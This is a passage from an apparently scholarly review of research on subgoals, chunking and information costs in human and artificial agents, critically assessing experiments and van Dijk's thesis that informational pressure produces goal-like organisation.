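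The predictions also differ when the agent has many journeys to make. In one eight-state graph from Correa and colleagues, a single bottleneck state joins two unequal parts. The planning model and betweenness both favour this state. Solway's method divides the graph into groups, so it predicts all the states along the boundary between them as subgoals. Tomov's method draws the boundary elsewhere to cut fewer links. Part of this disagreement arises because there is no agreed rule for translating groups into single subgoals.

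Correa and colleagues compared the models on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states. The results of the planning model with iterative deepening closely matched betweenness. For an agent that wanders at random, the best subgoals were usually the states with the most neighbours. So betweenness, which other researchers had used as a rule of thumb, approximates the best choice of subgoal for one kind of planner but not for all.

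### Which subgoals people choose

In Solway and colleagues' first experiment, 40 people learned the ten-state graph as a town, without ever seeing a map. They practised picking out the three neighbours of each location for 40 or 55 minutes, then chose a site for a bus stop that they could travel to from anywhere during later deliveries. After adjusting for chance, they chose the two bottleneck states first 4.4 times as often as the other locations. If this ratio is per location, about half of the first choices were bottleneck states.

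The result shows that people can work out the shape of a town from its local connections, but it is weak evidence of hierarchy. A bus stop is most useful where the average distance to other locations is lowest, which is at the two bottleneck states, so someone who never thought in subgoals would also have put it at one of them.

Two further experiments left out the bus stop and used a town with one bottleneck state in the middle. In one, ten people named either all the locations on a shortest route, in any order, or just one of them. They tended to name the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 people judged whether a location lay on the shortest route between two others. Their correct answers were faster for locations at the boundary between the two regions. These results fit the idea that people first plan how to get from one region to the other. They also fit a preference for places that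 lie on many routes.

The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi. The best hierarchy divides the puzzle into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing one boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Of 35 participants, 17 chose the solution with one crossing more often, and seven chose the one with two crossings more often. If people had no preference, a split at least this strong in the predicted direction would occur about 3% of the time. The experiment controls for route length, but the effect is modest.

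Correa and colleagues designed a larger test because the accounts agree on graphs with obvious bottleneck states. They drew 30 graphs at random from 1,676 suitable ones and recruited 952 people online, of whom 806 navigated efficiently enough for the analysis. The states appeared as icons in a random circular arrangement, so distances on the screen were no help, and during a journey participants saw only the links from their current state. After 30 longer journeys mixed with short ones, they answered three kinds of question:

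- which location they would visit on the way from one place to another (ten journeys)
- which location they would set as a subgoal for the same journeys, with the option of choosing none
- which location they would choose for instant teleportation if they did the task again

The next table shows how much better each model predicts the answers than random choice does. The values are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better. Within each column they are comparable, because all the regressions have the same form:

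| Model | Explicit subgoal | Location on the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Description length (Solway) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Groups of linked states (Tomov) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Number of visits during the journeys | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
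| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Planning cost, random wandering | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness fitted best for all three questions, followed by planning cost with iterative deepening. The regression coefficients for planning cost were 1.78, 1.63 and 0.73, so a state one standard deviation higher on that model's scale had about six, five and two times the odds of being chosen. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut to subgoals that save planning. Participants are unlikely to have calculated betweenness exactly, because that requires the shortest routes between all pairs of states. The short journeys were there to separate visits from betweenness, and the number of visits predicted the answers less well, so people were not simply naming the places they had visited most.

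These results are mostly people's answers to questions about subgoals, and their connection with behaviour is weaker. When several routes were equally short, the one a participant had taken passed through the subgoal they later named for that journey in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. People who chose subgoals more often tended to take shorter routes, but the correlation was only −0.29. The instructions had also suggested that setting subgoals might help, which could have encouraged people to plan this way.

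Participants also responded more slowly at the states they later named as subgoals. The planning model doesn't predict this, because it doesn't specify whether people plan before setting out or along the way. An agent that consults its goal again at certain places might well slow down there. But Correa and colleagues had not planned the response-time analysis in advance, and they did not compare a model based on new goal information. The experiment favours planning cost over description length, but it doesn't test the information account.

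### Programs that people write

We can't see the hierarchy in a person's head, so participants in a later experiment wrote their plans down. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025), they programmed a robot to walk around a grid and switch on lights. They could define up to four subroutines, each a list of instructions that the program can reuse.

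In one example, the robot takes 18 actions. A participant can write these in 13 instructions by putting three steps and switching on a light into a subroutine and using it three times. A seven-instruction subroutine used twice would also give 13 instructions, so an agent that only minimised program length would have no preference between the two. People did have a preference. They favoured both short programs and few actions, but they reused subroutines more than either of these could explain.

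Correa and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which each use of a subroutine makes its next use more likely, and it predicted people's programs better. People may prefer to reuse a subroutine because one they have just used comes to mind more easily. Total length doesn't capture this, because it counts every call to a subroutine equally. People also had to drag each instruction into place, so they may have preferred short programs partly because they took less effort to write.

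### Choosing a less precise answer

Researchers at Ulm University tested the idea behind Genewein and colleagues' recommender, that an agent with less capacity should make coarser distinctions. Eleven people, one of them the lead researcher, watched half-second clips of moving dots, some of which traced an ellipse with one of twelve degrees of roundness. Participants could place the ellipse's roundness in one of twelve narrow ranges for 1 point, one of six wider ranges for 0.8 points or one of three broad ranges for 0.6 points. Wrong answers earned nothing. The researchers made the ellipse easy, moderately hard or hard to see, and gave participants either 5 or 0.45 seconds to answer. Each person completed 600 trials for each of the six combinations of visibility and time limit.

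People chose less precise answers as the conditions became harder, which kept their accuracy from falling much. About 70% of answers were correct in the easy and medium conditions and 60% in the hard one. The researchers also measured I(W;A), the information about the ellipse in each person's answers, and compared the scores with the best possible for the same amount of information. Participants were about 70% efficient, where 0% is the best score possible without any information and 100% is the best score possible with the information they used.

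Their scores rose by 0.22 points for each additional bit, close to the 0.21 points that the theory predicts. This match is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the payment scheme already gives reason to expect a value near 0.2. Identifying the broad range takes 1.58 bits, the middle range 2.58 and the narrow range 3.58, so each step up in precision takes one more bit, and it adds 0.2 points.

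An unclear view of the ellipse could also produce the shift to coarser answers, without pressure to save information. Suppose someone would be right 60% of the time with a narrow range, 85% with a middle one and 98% with a broad one. The expected scores are 0.60, 0.68 and 0.59, so they should pick the middle range just to maximize their points. In line with this, models in which people see the roundness with random errors fitted the answers best. A model with separate limits for choosing the precision and choosing the answer predicted people's choice of precision even better.

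The basic information model also predicts that a person will use at most two neighbouring levels of precision in any one condition, but participants often used all three. The researchers supplied the coarse categories, as with the best-sellers in the recommender, so the experiment shows that people use such categories more when a task is hard but does not show whether they would invent them.

### Actions that run together

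People who practise a sequence of actions begin to carry out parts of it as units, which psychologists call chunks. In *Policy compression*, Lai (2024) explains this as a way to use less information about the state. She measures a policy's complexity by I(W;A), as Polani and Genewein do. If the agent also uses something it already knows, such as its previous action, only the information that the state adds counts toward the complexity.

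Suppose someone sees one of four pictures at a time and has to press a different key for each. If the pictures are equally common, each press needs 2 bits of information. Now suppose the pictures come in two fixed pairs, A then B or C then D, with each pair equally likely. Someone who remembers the last press needs 1 bit to start a pair and none to finish it, an average of 0.5 bits per press, and makes no more mistakes than before. Van Dijk's agent saved information in the same way, by remembering its last move.

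Lai reports experiments that confirm these predictions, in which people used chunks to exploit regularities in the order of events. In work published in 2022 with Huang and Gershman, she had applied the same reasoning to the savings from ignoring what one sees while carrying out a chunk. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024) provides evidence for the underlying trade-off. In three tasks, people favoured simpler policies and the actions they used most often, as an agent does when it stays close to its default behaviour. They simplified their policies further under time pressure. Models without a limit on information, including models that accounted for working memory, could not explain these results.

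Chunks can also save computation and time. Ramkumar, Acuna and colleagues (2016), in *Chunking as the result of an efficiency computation trade-off*, note that the computation needed to plan a movement grows exponentially with its length. Several short plans are easier to compute than one long one, but the resulting movement is less efficient. They conclude that a beginner should use many short chunks and reorganise them as practice makes harder computations possible. Wu, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off*, treat chunks as a compromise between speed and accuracy, and predict longer chunks when speed matters more.

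In these accounts, chunks end for different reasons. For Ramkumar and colleagues, a chunk ends where planning further ahead would take too much computation, even if the whole sequence is fixed. In the example with pictures, a chunk ends where the next action depends on something the person has not yet seen. Showing that people form chunks is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Testing people on a completely predictable sequence would be more informative, because someone who remembers their place in it needs no new information and so has no informational reason to divide it.

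### Forgetting at doorways

Van Dijk compared agents discarding goal information at doorways to people forgetting things as they walk through a door. The best-known evidence for such forgetting is an experiment that Gabriel Radvansky and David Copeland reported in 2006, in which people moved through a virtual building, picking up objects and putting them down on tables. After walking through a doorway, people were worse at recognising the object they were carrying or had just put down than they were after covering the same distance within a room. Radvansky and other colleagues found the effect again in 2011, including in real rooms. Going back to the original room did not restore people's memory.

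Later results were mixed. In 2021, Jessica McFadyen and colleagues described four experiments that used virtual reality, videos and real rooms. They found no significant overall effect of doorways on forgetting. Doorways made a difference only when participants also had to do a second task that occupied their working memory. Participants then wrongly said more often that they recognised an object.

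Neither outcome is much evidence for or against van Dijk's idea. His agent discards goal information it has finished using, but the participants knew that questions about the objects would follow, so they still needed that information after going through the door. An efficient agent would have kept it in memory, so van Dijk's account would also predict that people remember the objects. If they forget, the cause is probably something other than discarding information they have finished using, such as a change of surroundings that makes recent memories harder to retrieve.

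A better test would compare how well people remember information they still need with how well they remember information they no longer need. For example, people could follow an instruction to take the red door and then be asked unexpectedly, after going through it, what colour it was. The test would also need a place inside a room where the instruction stops being useful, and a doorway where it remains useful. Van Dijk's account predicts that people forget information where it stops being useful, whether or not there is a door there.

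### Setting the costs against each other

No experiment with people seems to have directly compared the cost of information with the cost of planning yet. The closest recent work combines or separates other pairs of costs. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) combines a limit on the information in a policy with a limit on how many actions a person considers, and its simulations show that the two limits interact. Considering actions takes effort before a choice, as planning does, but the model does not include a search through later steps.

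Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) try to separate the mental cost of a policy, which they measure by its information, from the cost of the time it takes. This is hard because policies that use more information about the state also take longer to put into action, according to the theory in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set size effects* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024). An experimenter could make planning harder by setting a tight deadline, but if this theory is right, the deadline would also leave people less able to use information. If their subgoals changed, either the harder planning or the reduced use of information could explain it.

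The choice of subgoals alone may not reveal the cost either. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that neural networks that learn to navigate graphs develop subgoal preferences similar to people's. If learning to navigate is enough to produce these preferences, finding them in people doesn't show which resource people were trying to save.

A more direct approach would be to make people look up their goal. The goal could stay hidden except for a moment after each key press, so that the experimenter can record where people need to see it again. The map could be fully visible to make planning easy, or hidden except for the nearest links to make it hard. In two rooms joined by a long corridor, people who limit their use of goal information should look again near the far end of the corridor. With only one possible goal and a hidden map, they should have no reason to look again, but they might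 still divide the route into stages to make planning easier.

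## Is informational pressure enough to explain goal-like organization?

Van Dijk concludes his thesis by arguing that, to explain or achieve some organisation, "simply assuming or imposing cognitive constraints may suffice". Structure is usually explained by an outside demand. For example, an agent develops a memory because remembering improves its performance, or subgoals because they help it to learn new tasks. Van Dijk deliberately chose scenarios without such a demand. Keeping to preferred paths, using a memory and dividing the world into regions did not improve his agents' performance, but all three appeared when he penalised information.

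He also infers that, in evolution, a structure that develops because it saves effort can appear before any behaviour that uses it, and new abilities can build on it later. If it developed only in response to a need, it would have to appear together with the behaviour that uses it.

As an explanation of real animals, people or machines, the claim depends on four premises:

- Using information costs the agent something.
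- Mutual information is a good measure of that cost.
- Real agents come close to the best trade-off between cost and performance.
- Nothing else in the model accounts for the structure.

### The cost of information

The idea that brains economise on information is almost as old as information theory, and an early version of it failed. Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow predicted that the brain would remove redundancy, or repetition, from sensory messages. Barlow later gave up this prediction for two reasons. The higher levels of the brain have many more neurons than the lower ones, which suggests that redundancy increases from lower to higher levels. A compressed code would also not suit the brain's tasks.

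Van Dijk replies that his hypothesis is about ignoring unimportant information, not removing repetition. Suppose someone receives two identical copies of a long letter. Attneave and Barlow expected the brain to throw away the second copy, whereas van Dijk's agent would ignore the paragraphs that don't affect what it will do. If the brain has to store everything it keeps many times over, each useless paragraph takes up more resources, so redundancy gives the agent more reason to be selective. The reply separates the two ideas, but it relies on the agent finding the important paragraphs with little effort, and often the agent would have to read the whole letter first.

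Some senses are so acute that they seem to have evolved without any trade-off. Light-sensitive cells in a toad's eye respond to a single photon. A viper's heat-sensing pits react to temperature differences of 0.003 degrees, and a blindfolded viper can strike within five degrees of the centre of its target. The fly *Ormia ochracea* can detect when a sound reaches one ear 1.5 microseconds before the other. If evolution always led to the best sense that physics allows, there would be no trade-off to study. Van Dijk answers that evolution has no fixed direction, and points to moths that have lost their hearing and birds that have lost the ability to fly.

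Such losses are weaker evidence than they seem that a sense burdens the animal, because an unused organ can also decay when selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. The acute senses do not refute the hypothesis, since a viper that needs precision to catch its prey may be on the best trade-off curve. Almost any sense, sharp or lost, therefore fits the hypothesis unless someone separately measures how much the sense burdens the animal and how much it helps.

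### Bits as a measure of the cost

Even if processing information takes energy, the amount of energy may not be proportional to the number of bits. In one of van Dijk's examples, a person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex. Another mechanism could produce the same movement by working out, extremely fast, every possible result of leaving the hand there. Both connect the same input to the same action, so by van Dijk's measure they process the same amount of information. He regards this as an advantage, because his conclusions then hold whatever the mechanism is. But the two mechanisms would use very different amounts of energy, and energy use is his reason for expecting pressure to limit information processing.

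The energy figure for the blowfly's retina also suggests measuring an agent's largest information load instead of its average. The figure is for a resting fly, so keeping the eye ready must use much of the energy, whatever the fly does with what it sees. Suppose an agent needs 2 bits about its goal at one step in a hundred and none at the others. It uses 0.02 bits per step on average, but its working memory must hold 2 bits. If the energy depends on the size of this memory, the agent saves nothing by consulting its goal less often. It saves energy only by reducing its largest load, even if the average goes up.

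Whether hierarchy develops can depend on which of these measures is right. An agent never gains by deciding in stages if each bit of information carries a fixed penalty, but it may gain if there is a limit on how much information each of its parts can handle.

Mutual information also depends on how often each situation occurs. In the hub example, the choice of door carried much less information when one room was more common than the others. Sinanović and Johnson argued that this dependence makes mutual information a poor measure of how well a real system processes information, because an experimenter cannot present stimuli exactly as often as they occur in nature. They proposed instead a measure, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, of how strongly the output responds when the input changes. Van Dijk answers that he can calculate all the probabilities in his simulations. For a real animal,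 however, one would have to know how often it pursues each of its goals.

### How close agents come to the optimum

Van Dijk's algorithms mostly find the best trade-off using complete knowledge of the environment. He does not offer them as a practical way to build intelligent agents or as a model of particular steps in evolution. The claim about real agents therefore depends on learning or evolution reaching roughly the same result, and the evidence for this is mixed. The robot on the circular track learned to clear obstacles from experience alone, and people who judged ellipses were about 70% efficient. But Genewein and colleagues' algorithm sometimes settled on a division of labour when the best solution had none, so structure can also appear because an agent has missed the optimum.

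Van Dijk discusses a further problem with preferred paths. They exist because a grid world usually has many equally short routes. In open space the shortest route is a single straight line, so an agent that must perform perfectly can't save information by choosing among routes. It would also need infinitely many bits to pick the exact direction from a continuous range. Van Dijk answers that agents hardly ever need to be perfect.

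A simple calculation supports this answer. Let an agent know where it is, let its distant goal be equally likely to lie in any direction, and let the agent set off in whichever of a few evenly spaced directions is closest to the right one:

| Available directions | Goal information (bits) | Average progress towards the goal, compared with a perfect heading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 90.0% |
| 8 | 3 | 97.4% |
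| 16 | 4 | 99.4% |

Each additional bit removes about three quarters of the remaining loss, so a few bits are enough for nearly perfect movement. An agent that accepts a slightly longer route also has several routes to choose from again. In a grid world, an agent can keep to preferred paths without taking extra steps, but in open space it has to take a detour, and it will do so only if saving information is worth the extra distance. The finding that preferred paths appear without reducing performance therefore depends partly on the grid.

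### What the task supplies

Pressure to save information does not produce organisation by itself. If the agent does not have to perform well, the minimum goal information is zero, and any policy that ignores the goal achieves it, including walking in circles or standing still. Van Dijk notes that setting β to exactly zero would allow any policy that uses no information. To find the best of these policies, he brings β close to zero instead, so that performance still counts a little.

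In these models, the designer also supplies the layout, the available actions, the goals and their probabilities, and changing them changes the structure. If all the goals in the hub example move to one room, the hub stops being an information transition, however strong the pressure to save information. Van Dijk accepts this dependence and believes that an agent's self-organisation can only come from the organisation already present in its environment, its goals and its embodiment, meaning its body and what the body can do. Limited cognitive resources force the agent to exploit that organisation, and its decisions then reflect it.

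This makes the claim that informational pressure is enough much narrower than it first sounds. Constraints on information may be enough once an environment, a set of goals, a body and a required level of performance are in place. His closing hypothesis is closer to this narrower claim. He recommends considering an agent's "embrainment", the properties of the cognitive system that makes its decisions, together with its embodiment.

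Informational pressure is not always necessary. In the hub example, each goal has only one shortest route, so every agent that always takes the shortest route has the same policy, whether or not it is penalised for using information. The layout, the goals and the requirement to take shortest routes are enough to produce the information transitions at the hub and the room entrances.

When several actions are equally good, informational pressure can affect behavior, but the size of the effect varies greatly. In the earlier example of a cell with four possible goals, the best possible policy used almost as much goal information as choosing at random between equally good moves. But on the circular track, looking ahead to save information cut the state information needed by more than nine tenths compared with choosing at random among the best actions. The robot's reward gave it no reason to keep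 obstacles down consistently, yet it did. This is much better evidence that the pressure affects behavior than an information transition in a world with only one good route.

To measure how much informational pressure contributes, one can repeat a calculation for an agent that chooses at random among equally good actions. Van Dijk made this comparison for preferred paths, but not for his maps of new and discarded goal information. The peaks around the doorways in those maps might look much the same without any pressure. Even where a structure does depend on pressure to save resources, pressure to reduce planning, learning or wiring may produce a similar one.

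### Goals before states

In van Dijk's model, all goals share one set of states, and each goal attaches its own rewards to them. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose instead that an agent starts with a goal, and the goal determines which states the agent distinguishes. *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, which Amir and Langdon wrote with Stas Tiomkin, traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that people group different objects as cups because they can all quench thirst, not because they are alike in themselves.

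In this theory, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Together with the environment, a policy determines how likely each experience is, and so produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a ranking of such distributions. If the goal g ranks two distributions P and Q equally, written P ∼ Q, they belong to the same "telic state", named after the Greek word for an end or purpose:

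telic state of P = { Q : Q ∼ P under goal g }

For example, someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes there as the same. If they also want a coffee, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that do not.

Telic states resemble the abstractions that form under an information penalty, but they arise for a different reason. Two routes belong to one telic state because the person does not care which one they take, even if telling them apart takes no effort. Under an information penalty, someone who would quite like a coffee may still not bother to find out which route passes the café.

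Lowering the penalty on information is one way to tell the two reasons apart. Groups caused by the penalty then split up, as the categories in Genewein and colleagues' recommender did, while groups that reflect indifference remain. Both kinds occur in van Dijk's work. When he allowed only three groups of goals for six rooms, the limit forced the agent to treat goals in different rooms alike. But when an agent ignores its goal's exact position in a distant room, the reason is usually that its best move is the same wherever in that room the goal is, so it would have no use for the exact position even without a penalty.

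The goals-first view also points to a choice the designer makes when defining the states. A state in the grid world includes the agent's position but not, for example, the colour of the floor. The designer has already left out details that don't matter to any of the agent's goals, so a calculation that starts from these states cannot show that saving information would have removed those details.

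So far there is little evidence that goals shape states in this way. Amir and colleagues analysed the behaviour of rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells, which differed in how much sugary liquid they gave or how soon they gave it. They assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted combination of three preferences: large over small amounts, short over long delays, and right over left. The weights that best fitted the real rats favoured large amounts and short delays significantly more than those for simulated rats that chose at random. The preference for one side did not differ significantly between the real and simulated rats.

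The study shows how to infer a goal from behaviour, given a set of possible goals chosen beforehand. It does not test whether the rats' goals determined which states they distinguished. Like van Dijk's model, the theory starts from the agent's goals and does not explain where they come from. It also assumes a given set of observations and actions. Amir and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that goals may shape observations and actions too.

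### Surplus information in a minimal sensor

If evolution keeps removing whatever an animal does not use, it is hard to see how senses could become more elaborate. An animal on the best trade-off curve gains nothing from a sharper eye unless it also has a behaviour that uses the extra detail, and the behaviour is useless without the eye, so both would have to improve at once. Van Dijk's solution is what he calls concomitant information, which a sensor takes in along with what the animal needs but which the animal's present actions do not reflect. A new behaviour can use this surplus first, and the sensor can adapt afterwards.

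His biological example is a balloon-like organ that tachinid flies use to detect head movements. In one species, *Therobia leonidei*, the organ has become an ear for finding the bush-crickets that the fly parasitises.

He tested the idea on a 7-by-7 grid where an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 5 for entering any of three dangerous cells. For a given goal cell, he calculated the optimal policy that uses the least information, then a sensor that preserves everything the policy needs and as little else as possible. With this sensor, the agent could also reach several other goals nearly as efficiently. In a second experiment, the agent took on one new goal at a time and extended its sensor for each. After seven goals, the sensor was almost good enough for all 46, and after about seven more it allowed optimal performance on every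 one.

Van Dijk attributes this to the data processing inequality, a law of information theory which implies that actions cannot contain more information about the state than the sensor that guides them. In his simulations, the sensor took in two to three times as much information as the actions contained. But the law allows the two amounts to be equal, so it does not guarantee that the sensor will take in more.

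A small example shows where the surplus comes from. Let there be three equally likely states. In the first the agent must go north, in the second it must go east, and in the third both moves are equally good. The policy that uses the least information tosses a coin in the third state. Two sensors can support this policy:

| Sensor | Information taken in (bits) | Information in the action (bits) | Surplus (bits) |
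|---|---|---|---|
| A different reading in each state, and the agent tosses a coin after the third | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Two readings, one of which appears at random in the third state | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The agent behaves the same way with both sensors, but with the second, the coin toss happens in the sensor. Van Dijk's method misses this possibility because it assumes that the reading and the action are independent once the state is known. That is true if a state always gives the same reading, but not if the sensor makes a random choice and passes it on.

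He did in effect try such a sensor, though only for comparison. It showed the agent only the move that the policy for the first goal would make. That is all the agent needs to reach the first goal, and it carries less information than the sensor he calls minimal. The agent performed significantly worse with it on many of the new goals. A strict pressure to save sensory information would therefore favour this sensor, which has no surplus information, and remove the advantage he wants to explain.

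Real sense organs may well have a surplus, because evolution can hardly tailor an eye or an ear so exactly to one behaviour. Pressure to save information would not be the cause of that surplus, and it does not drive the growth in these experiments either. In the second experiment, the agent improves its sensor because its performance over all 46 goals counts, and the pressure only keeps each addition small.

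### Three meanings of "subgoal"

Whether informational pressure explains goal-like organisation also depends on what counts as goal-like. A subgoal can be a *marked state*, which an observer identifies by applying some measure to the agent's behaviour. It can be a *target*, which the agent steers towards and reaches by another route if something blocks the usual one. Or it can be a *represented subgoal*, meaning that the agent has an internal variable that stands for the state and influences what the agent does.

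Two agents in the hub example show that an observer's measure cannot distinguish these meanings. The first has a table that lists a move for each of the 528 combinations of 33 cells and 16 goals. The second chooses a room, plans a route to its entrance, and then plans the last move to the goal cell. As long as nothing changes, they make the same moves, so every quantity that depends only on states, goals and actions is the same for both, including new goal information and relevant goal information.

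Now suppose someone closes one of the doors and opens a side passage to the same room entrance from the neighbouring corridor. The agent with the table keeps walking into the closed door. The agent that plans can go round, if it notices the change. To test whether the planning agent was steering towards the entrance or only towards the goal cell, one could open a gap in the wall right beside the goal, creating a shorter route that bypasses the entrance. An agent steering towards the entrance would still go there first.

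The optimal policy in van Dijk's grid worlds, recalculated for the new floor plan, would use the gap, because it counts only the steps to the final goal. The doorways in his maps are therefore marked states but not targets. Other work has gone further, usually because the designers supplied more:

| Result | Marked state | Target | Represented subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information transitions in grid worlds | Yes | No | Not part of the model |
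| Van Dijk and Polani's options | Yes | Only as a place where an option stops | The designers supply the options |
| Intermediate stops in Archer and colleagues' journeys | Yes | Yes, because each leg has its own policy | Not modelled |
| Codes in Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller | Yes | Partly | Yes, in a variable that the designers built in |

The codes come closest to all three meanings. There is some evidence of steering, because a forced code still helped the robot reach the corresponding colour in a different layout, which requires different movements. But the researchers had given the network a variable that could hold a subgoal. Although an information penalty may help determine what such a variable contains, none of these results shows that a penalty creates one.

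### Hierarchical behaviour without goal units

Psychologists have argued over a closely related question for decades. In 1951 Karl Lashley pointed out that people cannot produce a sequence just by linking each action to the next. The same action leads to different next steps in different tasks, so something has to keep track of the wider context. Most later models used a hierarchy of units in which, for example, a unit for making coffee activates one for adding sugar, which activates one for picking up the spoon. One such model, by Cooper and Shallice in 2000, also had goal nodes that controlled when activity could pass from one level to the next.

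Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a network that had no units for tasks, subtasks or goals. The network was recurrent, meaning that its internal units received their own previous activity as input at every step. It learned to use this activity and its perceptual input to produce each next action in making a cup of coffee. Some of its behaviour looked goal-directed. For instance, it kept sipping until the cup was empty, and used a packet of sugar and a sugar bowl interchangeably.

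The network also made human-like mistakes when the researchers disturbed its internal activity. It sometimes repeated a whole subtask after doing something else. As its errors became more frequent, a growing share were omissions, as in patients who have trouble organising everyday actions. Cooper and Shallice's earlier model had not reproduced either pattern. Botvinick and Plaut trained their network to produce correct sequences, not to save information. Hierarchical behaviour can therefore come from practising a hierarchical task, without an information penalty or an explicit hierarchy inside the agent.

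Their argument against separate units concerns tasks that overlap. Suppose a waiter's three regular customers take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar in their coffee, respectively. A single unit for adding sugar cannot produce three different amounts, while three separate units would not reflect how much the routines have in common. In a recurrent network, similar routines can share most of their internal activity and differ only where necessary.

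Errors are also connected with goal information. People's slips tend to occur where one subtask ends and the next begins. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, in *The Goal Circuit Model*, suggest that these transitions are less consistent because the next step depends on the task. For example, after adding sugar, a person may have to add milk if they are making coffee but not if they are making tea. If both drinks are equally common, that choice depends on 1 bit of goal information, while the movements for adding sugar depend on none. An observer who saw the person prepare the drink already knows this bit, so it is relevant but not new. The person has to remember it while adding the sugar, and a distraction can make them forget it. Such slips would therefore correlate more closely with relevant goal information than with new goal information.

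In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006), Cooper and Shallice objected to the network, concluding from arguments and additional simulations that an adequate account needs explicit schemas and goals that influence behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that several of the objections concerned superficial details of their program, not the theory. Cooper and Shallice (2006) rejected this reply in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed* and questioned some of Botvinick and Plaut's changes to the program. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also finds that the network cannot account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour, and proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy.

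The two sides disagree more about routine behaviour than about deliberate action. Botvinick and Plaut accept that people sometimes represent goals explicitly, and that their network would need additional parts to plan or solve problems. They doubt only that all routine behaviour depends on such representations. For example, it is hard to say what the goal of taking a walk is.

The network could switch from the sugar packet to the sugar bowl because the researchers had trained it on both in the same situations. It could have learned two interchangeable sequences without anything that stands for sweetness, even though the switch may look like steering towards sweet coffee. A decisive test would require a situation where both the packet and the bowl were missing and there was a jar of honey on the table. A person who wanted sweet coffee could reach for the honey, even if they had never used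 it in coffee before, but nothing in the two learned sequences would lead a system to do so.
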